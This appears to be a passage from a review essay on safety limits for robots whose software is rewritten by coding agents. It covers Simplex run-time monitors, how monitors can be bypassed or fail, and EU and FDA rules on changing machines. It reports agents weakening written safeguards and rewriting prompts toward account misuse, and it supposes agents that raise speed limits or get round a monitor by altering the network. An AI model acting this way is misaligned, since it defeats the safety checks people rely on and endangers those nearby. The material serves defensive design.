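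The simplest way to protect written safeguards is to stop the agent from editing them. In four runs where a model otherwise rewrote the instructions freely, So and colleagues restored the safety text after every edit. The final agents solved more ordinary tasks than agents from the other free-rewriting runs, and the weaker model misused accounts only 1.9% of the time. In the file-cleaning simulation, protecting just the rule to ask the owner before deleting anything kept all six agents safe and lowered task success by 5 points. The gate that tests the removal of each safeguard also kept them safe, but lowered task success by 35 points.

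Protecting the text of safety rules from changes does not ensure that an agent keeps following them. One agent added a tip outside the protected text that advised against extra account checks. GEPA, a widely available prompt optimiser, left the wording of the account rules unchanged in three runs, but in two of them it rewrote another part of the prompt to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. With those two prompts, the original model still obeyed the rules, but the weaker model misused accounts in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other. So and colleagues recommend keeping safety-critical behaviour outside what the optimiser can change and repeating the safety tests whenever the model changes. On a robot, that could mean enforcing a force limit in a separate controller instead of in the agent's prompt.

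## Fixed safety limits around robot software that changes

Engineers enforced limits from outside the changing software long before coding agents existed. In the *Simplex* design, new software controls a machine only while a simpler, trusted controller could still take over and keep it safe. A separate monitor checks this many times a second and switches controllers when the machine gets close to a limit. The general name for this kind of protection is *run-time assurance*.

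*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex as a way to update factories and defence systems while they run. The prototype balanced a pendulum upright. Audience members could rewrite its control software during the demonstration and add any bugs they liked, but could not make it balance worse than before. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. In aviation, the standards body ASTM published a practice for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021.

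### The three parts and the switching rule

A Simplex system consists of:

- a *high-performance controller*, which does the task and can be a neural network or a program that an agent keeps rewriting;
- a *safe controller*, which only has to prevent harm and may do no more than brake;
- a *monitor*, which reads the sensors and selects the controller whose commands reach the motors.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. For example, a kitchen robot's safe controller might be able to hold the arm still but not load a dishwasher.

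The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the safe controller can always recover. Let $F(x,a)$ be all the states the machine could reach before the next check if it takes action $a$ in state $x$. The high-performance controller may act only if

$$F(x,a) \subseteq R.$$

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a simpler version of this rule for a real pendulum with a neural network as its main controller. The state $x$ consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The researchers approximated $R$ by an ellipsoid,

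$$x^\top P x < 1,$$

where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. The left side is 0 when the pendulum stands upright and still, and it reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. At that point the monitor switched to the safe controller. It returned control to the network only after the value had fallen below 0.1, which kept the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When a strong push made the network lose control, the safe controller restored the balance.

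This monitor checked only the current state, not the states that the next command could lead to, so in principle one bad command could have carried the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues left out a check on those future states because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never arose in their tests.

The protection depends on several assumptions:

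- The sensors report the machine's state correctly and in time.
- The physical model behind $R$ matches the real machine.
- The safe controller works from every state in $R$.
- The limits cover every kind of harm that matters.
- The changing software cannot alter the monitor or send commands around it.

Engineers normally verify the safe controller in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks made while the system runs.

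### A faster robot and a fixed protective zone

Suppose a delivery robot brakes whenever its scanner detects something within 1 m. It takes 0.15 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At speed $v$, its stopping distance in metres is

$$d = 0.15v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2}.$$

| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.56 m | 0.79 m |
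| 1.72 m/s | 0.26 m | 0.74 m | 1.00 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.38 m | 1.56 m | 1.94 m |

A coding agent then raises the speed from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s to shorten deliveries. A 30 m trip now takes 12 s instead of 20 s, ignoring acceleration and braking. If the test course has no sudden obstacles, the acceptance gate records only an improvement. But if a box lands 1 m in front of the robot, the robot will hit it at about 1.9 m/s.

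A monitor could prevent this by capping the speed at 1.7 m/s, whatever the new software commands. It could also calculate the protective zone from the current speed, so that the zone extends at least 1.94 m ahead at 2.5 m/s. A monitor that only enforces the old 1 m zone would still let the robot crash, even if it worked as designed.

Even at the original speed, the 1 m zone is only long enough for stationary obstacles. The robot takes 0.9 s to stop from 1.5 m/s, and a person walking towards it at the same speed covers another 1.35 m in that time.

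### Tests on real robots

Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

The researchers set these limits by experiment, because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. To check the front zones, they drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When someone threw a cardboard box into its path, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The monitor slowed the rover where it got too close to the walls, and the rover completed the course.

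Unlike the rover, whose network did not change during these tests, the four-legged robot in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) learned as it walked through a real forest. A non-learning controller took over if an obstacle came within 1.2 m or the robot's height moved more than 15 cm from its normal 30 cm. The researchers compared their design, CogRun, with three earlier designs that also had a backup controller, and tested each design on 20 trips.

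| Design | Trips with a loss of balance | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 |

CogRun mixes the network's commands with actions that the backup controller took in similar situations, giving those actions more weight as the robot nears its limits. This may be why it did better, but zero falls in 20 trips is still compatible with a true fall rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

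With the earlier designs, the robot lost its balance in about a third of trips despite having a backup controller, so Simplex can't be assumed to keep a robot safe. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) claims that a similar design can guarantee safety at every stage of learning, whether or not the learning succeeds. That guarantee relies on a physical model of the robot, which can leave out much of what happens on a forest floor.

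### Hazards of unchecked changes

The evidence for the main hazards varies a great deal.

| Hazard | Status |
|---|---|
| A change improves the task score and causes more harm | Shown in simulation |
| A change works in simulation and fails on the robot | Observed, as failure at the task |
| A bad change causes damage that nobody can undo | Argued |
| Wear invalidates an old test | Shown in simulation for task success, argued for safety |
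| One faulty update reaches a whole fleet | Argued |

*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents simulated tasks with an obstacle that the prompt told them not to touch. It tested GPT-6 Astra alone and then with a library of stored skills and a neural policy. The test for task success ignored whether the agent disturbed the obstacle. With the obstacle close to the target, the additions raised task success from 36.9% to 56.9%. But the share of attempts that left the obstacle in place fell from 50.6% to 19.4%, and the share that completed the task without disturbing it fell from 30.6% to 11.9%.

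Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to the agent replaying unchanged skills from scenes without obstacles. They did not test the skills separately from the neural policy. But when the obstacle stood on the path instead of near the target, the same additions made GPT-5.5 disturb it less often.

A GPT-5.5 agent controlling a real robot arm moved an obstacle in 55% of 40 trials, although it had mentioned the obstacles in its reasoning. The researchers then added a program that rejected routes too close to an obstacle, along with rules for gripping objects from a safe side. These collisions fell to 17.5% of trials, and task success rose from 27.5% to 65%. Like a Simplex monitor, the route check ran outside the language model, but it relied on approximate measurements of the scene and had no verified safe controller to fall back on.

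**Differences between simulation and hardware.** All three of ENPIRE's coding agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Software can likewise pass a safety test in simulation and still be unsafe on the robot. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that modelling errors can make even a formally verified controller unsafe on a real machine. A Simplex monitor can catch unexpected behaviour by the new software because it measures the real state. But if $R$ was calculated with the same modelling error, the monitor may switch too late.

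Trial and error on a real robot can cause damage that nobody can undo. ASPIRE made about 176 simulated attempts per task with its newest model. If each attempt on a real robot had a 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage in 176 attempts would be 83%.

Sha and colleagues reduce this risk by first running the new software without letting it control the machine. The software receives live sensor data, and engineers can compare its commands with those of the old version before they switch over. This test can expose crashes and wild commands without physical risk. It can't fully show how the machine would respond to the new commands, because the old software still controls the machine.

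**Wear.** In the delivery example, the robot must brake at 1.45 m/s² or more to stop within 1 m from 1.5 m/s. Worn tyres, a heavier load or a polished floor could reduce its braking below that, which would make even the unchanged software unsafe. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a Simplex design for the undamaged machine may stop working. The nearest experimental evidence is from the SEAR benchmark, where finished robot programs succeeded less often in simulation when the hardware had hidden faults. An operator could repeat a braking test at regular intervals and after every repair, and lower the speed limit if the stopping distance had grown.

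Giving every robot the same update risks putting the same fault in the whole fleet. If 100 robots each receive a different update, and each update has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, one robot will be faulty on average. If all 100 receive the same update, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every robot has the same fault at once. ENPIRE's agents already copy successful changes between eight robots, so a fault could spread the same way.

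Installing an update on a few robots first is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If a fault appears once in 1,000 hours of operation, five robots running for 100 hours each have a 39% chance of revealing it. Once the update is installed on a fleet of 1,000 robots, the fault would appear about once an hour while they are all running.

Backup computers don't help if they all run the same faulty program. Sha and colleagues describe an "upgrade paradox" in systems where several computers vote on each command. If a minority run the new software, the others outvote them, however good the new software is. If a majority run it and it contains a bug, the whole system fails. Simplex avoids this because the safe controller runs different, simpler software. But an update to the monitor or safe controller could remove the protection from every robot at once. Such an update therefore needs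 stricter testing than an update to the task software, and it may also need new legal approval.

### Physical accidents

The falls and collisions in the forest happened to real robots whose controllers were changing as they walked. Cai and colleagues do not trace any of them to a particular update, and the rough ground may have caused some. Cai, Nesti, Xu and their colleagues describe no injuries in their hardware tests. Their papers present new methods and are not accident records, so they do not show whether self-modified software has already caused an accident in a factory or a home.

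### What the monitor can miss

Wrong sensor readings can make the monitor fail even if every other part works. At 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot stops with 21 cm to spare, so if its scanner overestimates distances by 30 cm, it will brake too late. Nesti and colleagues kept camera images out of the rover's safety functions because lasers measure distance more precisely, but a laser beam can pass through a glass door. A second sensor helps only if it fails under different conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated computing does not protect against faults that learned components share.

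A monitor also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote. Limits on speed and distance won't stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in a microwave. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that compares each command with a library of known hazards. When a dangerous task matches none of them, the system prompts the user to add a new entry. It did this in tests on a real robot, though the paper reports only qualitative results. The system must still recognise that an unfamiliar task is dangerous. A written limit can also be wrong, like the spherical reachability test that led the household robot to park too far from its target.

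Stopping is dangerous for some machines. The pendulum would fall if its motor lost power, and a four-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may topple over. An arm that stops while pressing someone against a wall keeps that person trapped. The safe controller therefore has to bring the machine to a safe state, which may require keeping it moving. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that switches between several safe controllers to improve its recovery, and reports that the robot stayed safe when faults were injected.

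Safety interventions can also interfere with the task. Xu and colleagues compared a neural policy with and without AEGIS, a filter that adjusts unsafe commands. The filter raised average task success from 57.8% to 67.5% but lowered success on longer tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. They explain that the filter can block a bad movement but cannot suggest a better route. An agent that could edit the filter might therefore weaken it, just as agents dropped written safeguards that lowered task success.

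ENPIRE freezes its limits before the agents start changing policies. Nesti and colleagues go further by running the rover's neural network and its safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer. Only the safety side can send commands to the motors, and it has no internet access. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) applies a similar separation to laboratory equipment that traps ions. An agent writes control scripts, and a filter simulates each one and compares the result with preset bounds before the script can reach the hardware. The filter stores its approvals to avoid simulating the same script again. If an operator later tightens the bounds, the old approvals stay valid until the operator cancels them manually.

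Separating the monitor from software that can change is not enough if the monitor's limits depend on that software. The rover's side zones were narrower than its front ones because wider zones would have caused many needless stops in the 2 m wide corridor. Nesti and colleagues considered them sufficient because the network's final layer could not command more than 1 m/s. The test with doubled commands broke that assumption. The rover still finished its one run without a safety stop, but the researchers had checked only the front zones at high speed. A self-modifying agent could remove the speed limit by replacing the network's final layer, without touching the monitor. To guard against this, the monitor would have to enforce the 1 m/s limit itself, or the side zones would have to be wide enough for the rover's top speed.

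## Rules for machines that change after they are approved

Product-safety law is mostly written for machines that don't change after their makers assess them. A robot that rewrites its own software can differ from the assessed version within a day. The law then has to specify which changes need a new assessment and who is responsible for them.

The European Union's main rules for robots are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse and factory robots but exempts motor vehicles, most household appliances and machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories.

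### What "self-evolving behaviour" covers

The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the phrase. The best guidance is in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose. According to them, compulsory outside assessment of safety software is meant only for systems that evolve through machine learning, not for software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

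It is unclear whether a neural network counts as self-evolving if its maker froze the weights before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the network's behaviour came from training and is hard to predict. The recitals give this view some support, since they justify the stricter treatment partly by the opacity of such systems and their dependence on data. But a frozen network can no longer learn, so the opposite reading is also reasonable.

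A coding agent raises a different problem because it may write an ordinary Python program that does no learning, and that program alone looks like the excluded kind of software. But a trained language model is still changing the robot's behaviour after sale. It would make sense to treat the agent and its programs as one system, but the Regulation does not settle this.

### Which parts need an outside assessment

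For most machines, the maker checks compliance itself and then attaches the CE mark. But an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a *safety function*, which is a function that protects against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. This rule applies whether the maker sells the system separately as a safety component or builds it into a machine. In a complete robot, the notified body assesses only the safety system.

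A camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and stops the robot when it detects someone therefore needs assessment by a notified body, while a learned grasping policy normally does not. The maker of a conventional device for detecting people can assess it without a notified body only if the maker follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

The notified body can examine a representative design, check each unit, or approve and audit the maker's quality system. If it certifies a design, the maker has to report every later modification that may affect compliance and get additional approval for each one. That would be impractical for safety software that changes every night.

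Approval of the quality system might suit a changing robot better, because it covers the maker's procedures for designing and testing, and the maker has to report changes to them. However, the Regulation does not address whether an agent's automatic acceptance gate could be one of those procedures.

### Limits and records

The Regulation's technical requirements include several that directly affect a robot that changes itself:

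- The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- A self-evolving machine designed for some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct such a machine at any time to keep it safe.
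- The machine must be able to show which software it needs for safe operation, and it must collect evidence of changes to its installed software.
- Such a machine must record data on the safety decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must cover five years from each upload.

An autonomous mobile robot must also work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on its risk assessment. Where a remote supervisor is relevant, the robot must not run while the supervision function is off.

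These rules may leave a gap in the records. The version log covers safety software, so after an accident, investigators might find that nobody was required to keep the old grasping code. By contrast, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive recorded every change.

### When a change requires a new assessment

After sale, a physical or digital change counts as a *substantial modification* only if it meets all of these conditions:

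1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes further protection necessary. This must be either a guard or protective device that requires a change to the safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must have the machine assessed again, or assess it themselves where the rules allow. Private users who modify their own machines are exempt.

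A planned change is therefore never a substantial modification, but the maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A maker could give a range of gripping forces, or simply write that the software will improve itself. The vaguer plan would cover more changes, but nobody could assess their risks in advance.

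### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems in general, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified (Article 43(4)). If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, are exempt. The technical documentation must describe these changes and the measures that will keep the system compliant.

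The Act also requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become inputs for later operation. Wrong pseudo-labels cause a similar problem in self-training.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's dates and its relation to machinery law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force*. The Machinery Regulation had been amended only once before, in 2024, to add procedures for emergencies.

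| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the move was contentious for a long time.

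The move leaves it unclear whether machines that change themselves will keep the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery requirements must reflect. The list includes the rules on risk management, documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale, but not Article 43, which contains the exemption. The Machinery Regulation has its own exception for planned changes, but a maker with a certified design still needs approval for any modification that may affect compliance. A change that the AI Act would exempt could therefore still need approval in a machine.

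### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for approving changes in advance. A maker of a medical device with AI software can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. The FDA then authorises the planned changes along with the device, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

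Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

- **The changes.** The maker describes each planned modification. One example would be retraining a program that reads X-rays so that it also works with another model of scanner.
- **The method.** The maker explains how it will develop, test and install the changes. This includes the test data, the measurements and the results that a new version must achieve.
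- **The impact.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will control the risks.

The guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The plan can include updates that install automatically, but it has to identify them. The test data should be separate from the training data. If a new version misses its targets, the maker should not install it under the plan.

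Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that changes within an authorised plan don't each need a new application. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if, for example, the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new intended use, such as diagnosing a different disease, also normally needs one.

The main difference from the EU Machinery Regulation is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the EU regulation, the maker of a robot without a self-evolving safety system can often plan the changes and assess their risks itself.

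### A warehouse robot that rewrites its software

Suppose a company sells a robot in the EU in 2028, before the new AI requirements apply. The robot has an arm on a wheeled base and moves boxes in an area where people also work. Each night, a coding agent revises the robot's program to fix the day's failures. A separate safety controller stops the base if a laser scanner detects anything within 1 m. The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s.

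The agent first rewrites the grasping code so that the gripper holds boxes nearer their centre. The maker had planned for such changes and assessed them for single boxes up to 10 kg. The new code has no safety function and creates no new hazard, so the robot needs neither a review by a notified body nor a new assessment.

A week later, the agent discovers that the robot works faster when it lifts two boxes at once. The upper box could slide off and hit someone. The Regulation requires control systems to prevent objects held by a machine from falling, so the robot no longer complies. Its maker should have designed the robot so that the agent could not make this change.

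It is less clear whether the two-box grip is a substantial modification. The maker might argue that its plan covered all improvements to grasping. And if restoring a one-box limit in software would fix the problem, the new grip may not require any new guard. The robot could then be unsafe and in breach of the Regulation without a "substantial" modification, though the maker would still have to correct it.

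Next, the agent raises the speed limit to 2.5 m/s. If the robot brakes like the delivery robot in the previous section, it can no longer stop within its 1 m protective zone. The rules clearly forbid this, because a machine may not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. A new assessment the next morning would not excuse a design that allowed the change.

The agent might also widen the protective zone to 2.5 m. That could make the higher speed safe, at least for stationary obstacles, but the agent's software would then be setting the limits of a safety function. If the software counts as self-evolving, a notified body must assess it.

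| Question | New grip on one box | Two boxes at once | Higher speed, same zone | Higher speed, wider zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change create a hazard? | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on testing |
| May the robot make it by itself? | Yes | No | No | Only if it cannot create a hazard |
| Is a notified body needed? | No | Probably not | Not if the safety system itself stays fixed | Yes, if the software counts as self-evolving |
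| Is it a substantial modification? | No | Unclear | Depends on the plan and the protection needed | Depends on the plan and the protection needed |

It is also unclear who is responsible if the warehouse adds another company's coding agent to a robot that came without one. A manufacturer's duties pass to the "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification, so they can't pass to the robot. The Regulation doesn't specify whether that person would be the warehouse operator who installed the agent or the company that supplies and runs it.

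### Approving a range of changes in advance

One argument for advance approval is that a machine can change too often for an assessor to examine each change. The household robot's agents, for example, produced 57 accepted skill changes in a few weeks. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous, because a robot with a known fault would have to either stop or keep running with it until someone approved the repair. And a maker that sets its pass mark in advance can't lower it after a disappointing result.

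For the warehouse robot, a plan like the FDA's might allow new grips on single boxes of up to 10 kg, with a fixed maximum force and no change to the speed or protective zone. Each new version might have to complete 598 test lifts without dropping a box. Passing this test once would show with 95% confidence that the version's drop rate is below 0.5%.

Frequent changes weaken that guarantee, just as repeated testing does for ENPIRE's policies. If every nightly version for a year dropped 1% of boxes, and the tests were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one version would pass. The plan would also have to limit how many versions the agent can test, or make the test stricter as the number grows.

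The main objection is that if an agent can write any code, its maker can't describe the changes in advance specifically enough for an assessor to judge their risks. An FDA plan works for a retrained X-ray program because the maker knows what will change and which measurements should improve. A coding agent might alter a robot's grip, add a new movement or replace the whole program.

One option is to approve limits on the machine's behaviour instead of a list of edits. The Regulation already requires a defined task and movement space, which fits this approach, and a separate safety controller can enforce limits on speed and force whatever code the agent writes. This makes advance approval reasonable for many changes to grasping. The case for letting the agent change the speed limit or protective zone is much weaker, because the approval depends on those limits.

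Even fixed limits cover only the hazards someone has foreseen. The robot could lift two boxes without exceeding its limits on speed, force or movement. The maker could limit it to one box at a time, but would have to think of that danger before the agent found that lifting two was faster.
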